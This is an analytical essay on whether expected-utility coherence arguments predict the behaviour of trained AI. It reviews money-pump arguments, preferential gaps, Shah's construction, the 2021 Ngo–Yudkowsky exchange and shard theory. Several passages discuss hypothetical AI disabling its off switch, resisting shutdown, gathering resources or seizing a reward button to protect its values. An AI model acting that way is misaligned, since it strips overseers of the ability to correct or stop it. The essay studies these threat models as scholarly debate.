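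An agent could learn from this to be cautious, and refuse any trade that might leave it worse off with no chance of leaving it better off. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a pump for cautious agents too. The agent starts with A, and an exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay a dollar to keep A.
2. Pay two dollars to keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for a slightly worse B.

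At offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse, since A and the worse B are unranked. At offer 3 it therefore takes B, because refusing could leave it with the worse B and could not get it anything it prefers to B. At offer 2 it compares B with A less two dollars, which are also unranked, so it might pay the two dollars. At offer 1 it therefore pays one dollar to avoid the risk of paying two, although it could have paid nothing by refusing all four offers.

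An agent that follows Thornley's rule escapes. Once it has refused to pay one dollar, it will not pay two, and once it has refused B, it will not take the worse version of B. If it turns down the first offer, it ends up with either A or B. Neither is worse than A minus a dollar, so it has no reason to pay.

The disagreement is therefore about whether rationality requires Decision-Tree Separability, which Gustafsson defends later in the book. The question matters less for AI than for philosophers. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he says that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects, and that it makes no difference whether anyone will ever meet a money pump. Pessimists are predicting what machines will do, and the pressure they appeal to comes from losing things. If a machine loses nothing by taking into account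 options it has refused, that pressure gives it no reason to stop, even if philosophers call it irrational.

### Whether agents would fill the gaps themselves

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once argued that preferential gaps need not make an agent exploitable. Soares persuaded him that the gaps still put it at a disadvantage. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps would do better by its own preferences if it committed in advance to filling the gaps.

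Their example is an agent made up of two people, John and David, who share a pizza. They swap it for another only when both prefer the new one. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is therefore unranked against both of the others, just as the album was unranked against the two versions of the egg.

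Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. With some probability, John would no longer veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability, David would no longer veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

Suppose they would end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30% without the contract, and 30%, 30% and 40% with it. David's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable, and that an agent free to commit itself will become a utility maximizer.

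They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs rigorous treatment, and list several problems with it. It requires David and John to agree about which offers are likely, and to think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade.

Thornley concentrated on this last problem. If the pair can see that pepperoni will be on offer after anchovy, John has no reason to veto the anchovy, and they need no contract. If they can't, they won't know what they missed and so won't feel any pressure to change. The remaining possibility, which Wentworth and Lorell mention, is that a far-sighted designer or training process fills the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. The pizza example can't settle whether training does this, because that depends on how training works.

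Even a far-sighted designer might gain nothing by giving an agent a firm preference between two options. Thornley imagines a short-sighted agent that chooses between A and B, taking A with probability p. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A. The other half, choosing A would have led to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. A firm preference would help only if the designer knew that one of these situations was more common.

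In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen presents theorems about agents with incomplete preferences and says that Wentworth and Lorell are wrong to claim that such agents play strictly dominated strategies. At the least, Wentworth and Lorell have not shown that every agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Their argument works for agents that can commit in advance but can't plan ahead while trading.

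Thornley's objection weakens the pessimists' case less than it may seem. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau removed completeness from a standard set of axioms and found that a set of expected utilities, instead of a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. Such an agent is like a committee of maximizers that acts when its members agree. If every member would do better with the off switch disabled, no disagreement would stop the committee from disabling it. The objection does leave room for agents that are not single maximizers, and Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI that lets people shut it down, but a gap makes an AI safer only if it lies between the right options.

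### Shah's construction

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah grants the pessimists' theorems but argues that they imply nothing about what an AI will do, because a utility function can represent any behaviour.

1. Write down the agent's policy, which gives the action a that it takes after each possible history h of observations and actions.
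2. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every moment, and any other action would have scored less, so it maximizes U. For example, a robot that only twitches scores 3 over three moments, while one that stopped once to pick up a coin would score 2. The twitching robot is an expected-utility maximizer, and no one can exploit it, because it prefers nothing to twitching. Yet it doesn't seem to have any goals. The same is true of an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A.

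Shah's construction also limits the pessimists' claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A utility function that assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe is slightly wrong, but it leads only to a stubbed toe. The claim is plausible only for an AI that is slightly wrong about a broad goal, such as what people care about.

The trick works because U is defined over whole histories. If outcomes are instead snapshots of the world at one time, the axioms rule out more behavior. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences are about snapshots, and points out that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything we might be interested in.

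Money pumps face the same difficulty. The agent that paid three cents to get its apple back lost out if it cares about fruit and money, but it got what it wanted at a fair price if it most prefers the sequence apple, quince, pear, apple. Thornley argues that we can't say whether an agent that pays to go from vanilla ice cream to strawberry to chocolate and back is wasting money until we say what its preferences are about. Gustafsson deals with the problem by counting two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. That may be a good rule for philosophers, but an AI won't necessarily sort outcomes that way.

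Together, Shah's and Thornley's objections create a problem for the pessimist whether the AI's preferences are defined broadly or narrowly. If they can be about any detail of its history, every possible AI is a maximizer, so calling an AI a maximizer predicts nothing. If they are about a limited range of outcomes, such as fruit and money, calling an AI a maximizer does rule out some behavior, but then an AI can have preferential gaps between those outcomes without losing anything.

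A natural reply is that the argument was always about simple utility functions over outcomes in the world, not twitching robots. Shah partly agrees. He expects an AI that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it to pursue goals most of the time, because people can only write down fairly simple functions. He also agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. But both points depend on what people would build and how they would design it, which no theorem about rational choice establishes.

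Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replies more fully that an agent that becomes more consistent will probably end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it is indifferent to exchanging anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it may settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue exchanges, or something unrelated to balls. It will also waste less and pursue its goals more effectively, because its preferences will no longer conflict. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other won't get far in either direction, and an agent with conflicting preferences has much the same problem.

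This seems right for an agent that already wants ordinary things, such as money or clicks, but wants them inconsistently. Grace says her argument covers entities that already have something like preferences, and she leaves open how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Heuristic-agent optimists doubt that trained networks have such preferences, and her argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

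### Bales's three claims and the missing premises

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the whole chain of reasoning. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists three claims that would let us predict how future AI will behave: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximizers will do. Bales argues that all three are false, but he thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way the argument fails.

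Thornley's rule is evidence against the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility, and Shah's construction is evidence against the claim that we can predict what maximizers do. AI Impacts considers whether AI will avoid exploitation in the first place, and sets out roughly what would have to be true for a weakness to make an agent change. The agent has to be able to detect the flaw, which may be hard if it lies in the relations among thousands of preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to be worth acting on. The agent also has to see the loss as a reason to become consistent and be able to change its own preferences. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its developer, could make the change instead. But a developer would mostly want the AI's preferences to match the developer's own, and consistency might come only as a by-product.

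The theorems do establish that if an agent's preferences over some set of outcomes are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, it chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility over those outcomes. Gustafsson's pumps add that an agent with circular preferences can lose out even when it sees every offer coming. To get from there to a prediction about AI, the pessimists still owe four premises:

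1. The AI has preferences about a limited range of outcomes, so that calling it a maximizer rules some behaviour out.
2. It ranks all of those outcomes, even though it could leave some unranked and lose nothing.
3. Its inconsistencies cost enough, in situations it will really meet, that the AI or its makers will remove them.
4. The utility function that results is a simple one about the state of the world, so that the AI has reasons to gather resources and to resist being switched off.

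Pessimists need to show only that trained systems come close to the ideal expected-utility maximizer in the respects that make it dangerous, not that any of these conditions holds exactly. One of Thornley's critics pointed out that an extremely powerful AI could violate an axiom only in its preferences about choices it never faces. Strictly speaking, no utility function would then represent its preferences, but it would be just as dangerous. To show that trained systems come close enough, pessimists would need evidence about training, including whether it pushes networks towards consistency at all.

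## Checking whether the theorems apply to trained systems

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned Yudkowsky about the applicability claim in a 2021 online chat that Soares moderated. Ngo agreed that an AI would be very dangerous if it had a great deal of what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their probable results. He didn't attack the proofs, but he doubted that this abstraction is much help in understanding the AI systems that people will build before they reach that point. In the comments, several readers argued about who had to prove what.

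### A correct argument about the wrong subject

Ngo and Yudkowsky began with recursive self-improvement, an abstraction that could already be compared with actual progress in AI. The term describes an AI that improves its own design and uses the improvement to find further ones. Yudkowsky had argued about it with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. AI then advanced because engineers applied far more computing power to neural networks, and by 2021 they had GPT-3, a capable language model that had not redesigned itself.

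Ngo concluded that powerful abstractions get messier in practice, which usually makes them less applicable. Yudkowsky denied that his abstraction had failed. He compared it to a company's theory of how to scale an app to a million users, which may be sound even if the company goes under first because it can't hire programmers. He still thinks a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself very quickly if people lost control of it.

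Ngo replied that a forecast needs the further premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it less relevant. If that premise is false, an argument that is correct about the abstraction is still wrong about the future. Yudkowsky agreed, adding only that people should state such premises explicitly. This is a substantial concession, because the claim that the theorems apply to trained systems consists mostly of this premise, and no theorem about rational choice supports it.

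Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect the surprise to come here in particular. He accepted that another revolution in AI might well come, but he compared expecting it to bring a particular benefit to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. Ngo answered that he was thinking of a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism, and that he would rather clarify Yudkowsky's model than defend one of his own. That is a sceptic's position, and it gives no reason to expect a pleasant surprise. Deep learning was also a surprise, and it brought powerful AI sooner than Yudkowsky had expected.

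### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

Ngo asked whether the theory's predictive successes, for instance in economics, were important evidence for it. Scientists value advance predictions because a theory's supporters can't adjust it to fit a result they don't yet know.

Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as deeper evidence, since evolution trained humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's deep predictions seldom look new, because people had already made shallow versions of them. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist announcing that humans will enjoy activities connected with reproduction, such as orgasms, and a listener objecting that everyone knew this. Yudkowsky said that only evolutionary psychology specifically predicts it, since organisms might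 instead have wanted things connected with rolling down hills.

Ngo accepted that most of what a theory predicts will already be known. But people have used the theory of evolution to make many new predictions, and he expected the same of expected utility theory if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky then predicted that if engineers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to decide how to divide its resources between competing plans. Ngo pointed out that he had asked for successful predictions, and nobody could count this one as a success in 2021. The prediction is still the most useful thing either man said about whether the theory applies to trained systems, because researchers can measure how consistently a trained model chooses.

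As an example of a prediction that had already come true, Yudkowsky said that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and prefer actions that probably lead to what they want. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo said that any theory can fit what we already know. Yudkowsky said this was false, because a theory fits everything only when someone derives its predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky was deriving them correctly, and that people have often misapplied evolutionary psychology in ways that are hard to detect without advance predictions.

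Both have a point. A known fact can support a theory if the theory made it more probable than rival theories did. The fact that people want things is evidence against the theory that they act at random, but not against the view that they are bundles of learned heuristics, because that view also leads us to expect it.

The Apollo example has the same problem. The moon landings show that a training process can produce minds that carry out long projects unlike anything they were trained on, which should worry anyone who expects heuristics to stay confined to familiar situations. But most people break the independence axiom, as the million-dollar gambles showed, so people got to the moon without being expected-utility maximizers in the theorems' sense. This weakens both the claim that great capability requires coherence and the claim that a lack of coherence would keep us safe.

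An earlier exchange suggests why Ngo kept asking. He had described an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour. Yudkowsky said that an observer might see honour as something that helps the agent reach a destination. Ngo mentioned people who refuse to kill on principle, without thinking of this as a means to an end, and Yudkowsky answered that such people merely fail to notice the structure of their own minds. Yudkowsky may be right. But if the theory fits both taking the money and refusing it, we need a way to say in advance what behaviour would not fit.

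Yudkowsky asked what prediction Ngo expected from a theory this simple, and whether he would call addition or probability a deep theory. Ngo said he would, and that probability had made successful novel predictions through the central limit theorem, which implies that sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, including the rules for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this was too easy a way to win and had little bearing on whether such algorithms appear inside advanced AI. Ngo found the examples "better than nothing".

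### How much confidence retrospective evidence allows

Yudkowsky also argued that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings. He thought anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

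Yudkowsky's answer was to lower his confidence and carry on. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who can work out which way is probably north without a tested theory of forests. If his evidence were as strong as the evidence for thermodynamics, he would state his conclusion as flatly as people say that perpetual motion machines don't work. Since it isn't, he says that things look a certain way and that we should watch for a miracle. This is a reasonable way to choose a working hypothesis, but it is harder to reconcile with his having told Ngo that the chance of a miracle saving us was below 10%. He attributed much of that low figure to our being unprepared to take advantage of a miracle, which is a claim about people and institutions and would need its own evidence.

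If advance predictions are the standard, the optimists' theories must meet it too. Ngo thought that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had strong arguments for expecting substantial progress before AI began to improve itself rapidly. Near the end of their discussion, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's essay on the subject. Yudkowsky asked in return what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. He said that much of the essay explained why those theories shouldn't have to fit even the known facts about human evolution.

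In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 was evidence for a rival view. Yudkowsky thought it was some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. So Yudkowsky does give rival views credit for successful advance predictions.

### Who has to show that the theory breaks

One reader, who writes as dxu, thought Ngo was trying to take a shortcut by asking why expected utility theory hasn't made more predictions. As an analogy, dxu used the conservation of energy, which Noether's theorem derives from a symmetry, namely that the laws of physics are the same at all times. Someone who has understood the derivation can't coherently imagine our laws without conservation of energy. To shake that person's confidence, a critic has to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws lack the symmetry. Similarly, dxu argued, a critic of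 expected utility must identify a relevant difference between some part of the theory and the way advanced AI will think, and explain how that difference undermines the conclusion.

The example supports Ngo better than it supports dxu. Physicists can use Noether's theorem to derive conservation of energy if the symmetry holds, but they need observations to find out whether it does. The symmetry does not hold exactly in an expanding universe, where light loses energy as space stretches. The theorem remains true, but conservation of energy no longer follows from it on the largest scales. Nobody has yet made the corresponding measurements for advanced AI. To support the coherence argument, those measurements would have to show roughly what its four missing premises state.

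Ngo replied that dxu had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed grand theories that connect advanced AI with capitalism, symbolic logic, and ethics. If we had to believe each theory until someone found its faulty step, we would have to believe all of them. Ngo was happy to use any of them as a way to think about AI, but he thought Yudkowsky's conclusions needed something much more fundamental.

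Another reader suggested that bad grand theories are easy to spot because counterexamples come quickly to mind. For example, an AI that kills everyone doesn't look like the next stage of capitalism. Ngo answered that a believer would call it the natural end of capitalism's growing destructiveness, or recall that Marx expected capitalism to destroy itself. Ngo added that Yudkowsky may be entitled to trust an intuition he has tested for twenty years, but that an outsider who doesn't have time to develop it can fairly ask for evidence that it is reliable.

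Pollock's red lamp example helps explain why dxu and Ngo disagree. We normally trust our eyes, so we need a specific reason to stop, such as learning that a red lamp is lighting what we see. We have no such default reason to trust the step from a theorem about ideal agents to a prediction about neural networks, so dxu's demand is fair only after a pessimist has given us one. Thornley partly met that demand two years later by identifying completeness as the axiom that the coherence argument had failed to support.

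Yudkowsky said in the thread that Ngo was confusing empirical theories with bodies of valid reasoning, such as probability theory and arithmetic. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical theory, which people can come to trust when it predicts an unknown planet. Yudkowsky argued that people should have asked Newton how he knew the planets moved as his equations described, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful by showing them something valuable it had made. Similarly, he thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction.

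Whether trained networks resemble expected-utility maximizers is the right question, and Yudkowsky has the burden of answering it. If expected utility is like calculus, its proofs can't establish whether they do. He said that properly explaining the difference between the two kinds of idea would take a series of essays he didn't have time to write.

Before asking whether the abstraction fits AI, Ngo wanted to know whether it was definite enough to predict anything outside a few artificial settings. He compared applying it to neural networks with applying fluid dynamics to the economy, where money also flows and conditions can also be turbulent. Similarly, if the investor George Soros told Ngo that reflexivity, Soros's theory of markets, predicted some event, Ngo couldn't check whether it did. Ngo most wanted Yudkowsky to explain the whole idea, but that had proved difficult. Ngo's second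 choice was impressive advance predictions, because a vague metaphor can't produce them.

### Two predictions from the readers

One commenter suggested that reinforcement learning already provides what Ngo wanted. Much of the field relies on the Bellman equation, which in a simple form is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Suppose one action earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but has a 50% chance of leading to a state worth 4. The second action is worth 2, so the present state is worth 2. A program can start with random values, adjust them until they satisfy the equation in every state, and then play optimally by choosing the best action in each one. DeepMind used a version of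 this method to train networks to play Atari games.

Ngo said the example was helpful but that he would have to think about it. The example shows that expected utility is an excellent tool for building certain agents, but the engineers built the consistency condition into the training procedure. Training a language model to predict text imposes no such condition, so the Atari results don't show whether the model will end up satisfying one.

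A bacterium, which nobody designed, needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other supplies, and it can often turn one chemical into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any moment we can assign each chemical a value so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs.

Suppose a bacterium can spend one unit of energy to turn A into B, and can turn B back into A without recovering that energy. The values below are invented, and a unit of energy is always worth 1.

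| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | A + energy → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is plentiful | 5 | 7 | 6 becomes 7, so it runs | 7 becomes 5, so the cell suppresses it |
| B is plentiful | 7 | 5 | 8 becomes 5, so the cell suppresses it | 5 becomes 7, so it runs |

No set of values allows both reactions to run at once, because the first requires B to be worth at least 1 more than A and the second requires A to be worth at least as much as B. A cell that ran both would lose a unit of energy each time around the cycle, much as the fruit trader lost a cent on each swap. In a real network the loop might pass through dozens of reactions, which makes the prediction more than common sense.

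The prediction can rule something out only if we require fresh fuel to be worth more than spent fuel, which is an assumption about what the cell is trying to conserve. Without that restriction, we could define a chemical's value as the negative of its free energy. Chemical reactions run from higher free energy to lower, so every reaction that runs would raise the total value, including both halves of a wasteful cycle, and every bacterium would pass the test. Shah's example of the twitching robot shows the same weakness in unrestricted utility functions.

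So far this involves utility but not probability. Wentworth extended it to organisms that store resources for an uncertain future. Suppose stored fat is worth 8 in a famine and 2 in plenty, and the organism treats it as worth 3.5 now. It then acts as though the chance of famine were one in four, since ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 2 = 3.5. If stored iron is worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, the same organism should treat it as worth 3. If it instead treats iron as worth 5, it acts as though the chance of famine were three in four, so no single probability of famine fits both choices.

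Wentworth knew of no experiments on the question and called these advance predictions. He expected exceptions, especially in cells' signalling networks, where a cell may burn energy to respond quickly. If a cell seemed to waste resources, he would expect biologists to find that the waste served a purpose. One reader objected that this seemed to protect the theory from refutation. Wentworth replied that if biologists investigated and found no purpose, the result would count heavily against expected utility theory. Ngo welcomed the example and said collecting more was among the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky's understanding and other people's.

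Biologists had been studying closely related questions for decades. They call a loop that only burns energy a futile cycle. One of the best known involves two enzymes in sugar metabolism. One uses fuel to attach a phosphate group to a sugar, and the other removes it. Cells largely avoid running both at full speed, because some of the chemical signals that activate one enzyme inhibit the other. Some animal tissues do run futile cycles and produce useful heat that way, which is the kind of exception Wentworth allowed for.

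His values also closely resemble the shadow prices in flux balance analysis, a method for modelling an entire metabolism. The modeller lists the cell's reactions, requires the cell to make each chemical as fast as it uses it, and calculates which combination of reactions gives the fastest growth. The calculation also yields a shadow price for each chemical, which is how much faster the cell could grow with slightly more of it. Reactions that would lose value at those prices stay idle. But the modeller gets the prices by assuming that the cell maximizes growth, so only a comparison with real cells can test that assumption.

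Such comparisons have given mixed results. The bacterium *E. coli* at first grows more slowly on glycerol than the model predicts. In 2002 Bernhard Palsson's group reported that it had evolved to the predicted rate after 40 days, or about 700 generations, of selection for faster growth. Five years later Uwe Sauer's group compared eleven possible objectives with the reaction rates measured in *E. coli* under six conditions, and no single objective fit all six. Both studies predate Wentworth's proposal and did not test it in the form he gave. They suggest that sustained selection can remove waste under constant conditions. They also suggest that the quantity an organism appears to maximize may change with its surroundings, whereas the pessimist's argument requires an AI whose goal stays the same when its surroundings change.

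### Momentum and fitness

Ngo's doubts went back at least to *Realism about rationality* (Ngo, 2018), which compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an exact equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the entire organism and its environment. Ngo used "realism about rationality" to mean the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. People who hold this belief find it natural to think that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, or that contradictory preferences are very bad even in someone who is good at avoiding money pumps.

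Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because intelligence is messy in animals, people and neural networks. He later added that the core of the disagreement was how much we can learn about the AIs we are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence, which is the same issue as the applicability claim.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this didn't make it less worth studying. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness from first principles, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. Another commenter answered that people can build long chains of reasoning only on concepts that give very precise predictions, because small errors accumulate. Demski gave the counterexample of kin selection, a theory biologists built on the concept of fitness to explain why animals help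 their relatives.

Their disagreement matters more for MIRI's predictions than for its research. An imprecise theory of agency could still help engineers notice dangers in a design, which would justify some research on the theory. Predicting extinction with more than 90% confidence requires a series of inferences from the same theory, so accumulated errors matter a good deal.

A different reply challenged Ngo's idea of messiness. We don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but we do expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents. Similarly, there could be a simple theory of intelligence in general, even if each particular mind is complicated. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the pessimists' problem. Even with a general theory of which minds are possible, we would still have to study a particular trained system to learn which kind it is.

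Another commenter in the thread pointed out that better algorithms are often messier. The method students learn for multiplying two n×n matrices takes a number of steps proportional to n³. Mathematicians have reduced this to about n^2.8 and then about n^2.4, but each improvement is considerably more complicated than the last. So greater capability need not bring a system closer to a simple ideal. The reply was that mathematicians can still prove limits on how fast any such method could be. But a limit on performance doesn't describe how the program works inside.

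By 2025 critics were asking for predictions from MIRI's whole style of research. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that he couldn't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet. A commenter replied that people exist, and so do moderately capable AI models that anyone can query cheaply. The commenter saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it has no implications for people or those models. A second commenter listed successes of pure thought, including Turing's account of computation and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. The first answered that scientists came to rely on such ideas after comparing them with observations. Altair told another critic that he did want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked for examples of such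 predictions.

Ngo also commented on that essay, which Altair had posted on 17 August 2025. He wrote that he had changed his position dramatically over the last few years and now basically endorsed "something very close to" rationality realism, though he would need to reread his old post to know how close. In particular, he thought we should treat sociology and ethics much more like we treat physics. When asked to explain, he linked to related writing and said it was the closest thing he had to an explanation.

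Pessimists can fairly cite this as a change of mind by one of their more careful critics, but the change concerns whether a precise theory of intelligent agency exists. Someone can be confident that one does and still doubt that we have it. Ngo did not write that trained networks are expected-utility maximizers, or that Yudkowsky had by then produced the predictions Ngo asked for in 2021.

### Whether incoherent agents have a reason to change

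The pessimists' case doesn't require the first powerful AIs to be coherent. Soares has written that they will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal, and that their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. He therefore describes present networks much as the optimists do. The pessimists' claim is then that the theorems will come to apply, which requires some pressure that makes an incoherent system more coherent.

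The money pump is usually offered as the agent's reason to reform its preferences, but Grace has questioned whether it gives one. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with an apple and $3, sells the apple for $1, then buys it back for $2. It now has an apple and $2, a dollar less than it started with. But the agent considers $1 as good as an apple and an apple as good as $2, so by its own preferences $1 is as good as $2, and losing the dollar doesn't matter.

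The inconsistency affects everything the agent can trade. If it thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is also worth either one apple or two. Grace compares this to logic, where any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The agent can justify becoming more coherent because it lost a dollar, or less coherent because it found every trade along the way acceptable. Saying that the loss should outweigh the trades requires a standard from outside the agent's preferences.

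She also notices that people with slightly inconsistent preferences don't feel indifferent between everything, and that people seem to get more coherent over time. She asks for an explanation, preferably one that would also apply to an alien mind such as an AI. Perhaps some of our preferences are much firmer than others. Most of us are surer that $2 is better than $1 than we are about the price of an apple, so when we notice the conflict we change the price. An AI with a few firm preferences and many weak ones might become more coherent in the same way. We can't tell from the money pump argument whether training produces such preferences, so we would have to study the networks themselves.

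Pressure toward consistency could also come from outside the system. Reinforcement learning tends to weaken wasteful habits, as the Arbital article pointed out, whether or not the system has any preference against waste. This avoids Grace's puzzle, because the developers' score supplies the missing standard. But training then removes only the inconsistencies that lower that score in the situations it covers. An AI might become very consistent about debugging software and remain inconsistent about whether it prefers to stay switched on, if nothing in its training ever depended on that. Pessimists therefore need to give a reason to expect consistency to spread from tasks to everything else. Yudkowsky suggested to Ngo that coherence is a simple pattern and that simple patterns generalize widely. Coherence in general may be simple, but a system could also learn the narrower pattern of finishing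 the task it has been given, and Yudkowsky's suggestion doesn't settle which it will learn.

It also matters when AI systems become dangerously goal-directed. Soares thought a central disagreement in the 2021 conversation was whether AI would be useful but not yet dangerously goal-directed for a fairly long period, so that people could study it and learn to align its successors. In a write-up after the conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about GPT-3, which Yudkowsky had called a shallow memorizer of patterns. Ngo argued that there is a continuum from memorization to general intelligence, because a system that has to remember more and more patterns must begin to understand them at a higher level. If he is right, there may be many intermediate systems to learn from. He would still have to support his own applicability claim, by showing that lessons from those systems carry over to more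 advanced ones.

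## Judging the account of networks as bundles of heuristics

Heuristic-agent optimists also make an applicability claim, because they use an account of present networks to predict how later ones will behave. The most detailed version of that account is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. It began as a hypothesis about people, and its main example is a baby who learns to drink juice.

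### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner assume that the genome sets up the brain's learning process and some simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar. They think the genome can't directly encode a desire for juice, because the concept of juice forms at an unpredictable place in the brain. The desire has to be learned, in roughly these stages.

1. The baby happens to get some juice in its mouth. The reward circuit fires, and the brain strengthens the computations that came just before, such as those that moved the arm. After enough repetitions the baby has a reflex: if there is juice in front of it, it grabs the juice and drinks.
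2. The brain is also learning to predict what it will see and hear next. This gives the baby a rough model of the world, in which the juice still exists when it is out of sight.
3. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn round. The reflex does the rest, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Because the baby's model placed the juice behind it, the brain connects that part of the model with turning round.
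4. The baby starts to plan in a crude way. When it predicts that a movement will bring juice into view, it makes the movement, and reward strengthens this habit too.

A shard is a set of computations that formed in this way around one kind of reward and that influences decisions mainly in situations like those where the reward came. People have several reward circuits, so the baby also acquires shards for friendly adults and other things. If it kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult, it would reach neither, so learning favours a way of settling on a single plan. Pope and Turner picture the shards as bidding for plans. They estimated that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

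Parts of this account fit what is known about brains. One reader pointed out that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a primitive fish, in very similar terms. They say that separate brain regions for behaviors such as fleeing and mating send signals of varying strength to the striatum, which gives the strongest signal control of the muscles. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research on learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make people's values depend less on the situations in which they learned them.

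The reader who mentioned the lamprey also objected that genes influence political attitudes, although nobody is born with the concept of a political party. Turner answered that genes probably also influence mathematical ability without containing any mathematics, perhaps by adjusting how particular brain regions learn. That is a reasonable answer, but it means evidence of heritability can hardly count against the theory.

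### What reward does to a network

Turner drew a more general lesson about AI, which is that reward shapes a network without thereby becoming its goal. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning. In the simplest of them, after the network takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm makes this adjustment:

change in weights ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s).

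Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. R only determines how far to move them. Engineers usually subtract an estimate of the expected reward from R first. The formula doesn't give the network a preference for R, or even access to its value.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were mostly about trash. Turner questions the common expectation that a clever enough robot would seize the button. A robot that cared about trash and understood the button would realize that pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons, and that less trash would reach the bin.

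Turner's argument, if it works, removes one route to a dangerous AI by relying on another, because it depends on the robot protecting its present aims from change, which is one of the drives that Omohundro warned about. Pope remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using the button to change its values.

He also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce something that seeks reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that seek fitness. And if the robot's target is always the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as it selects for reward. Yudkowsky could agree with all of this, since he uses the same fact about evolution to argue that nobody can predict what a trained system will want. Ngo, who had made a similar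 point, thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake.

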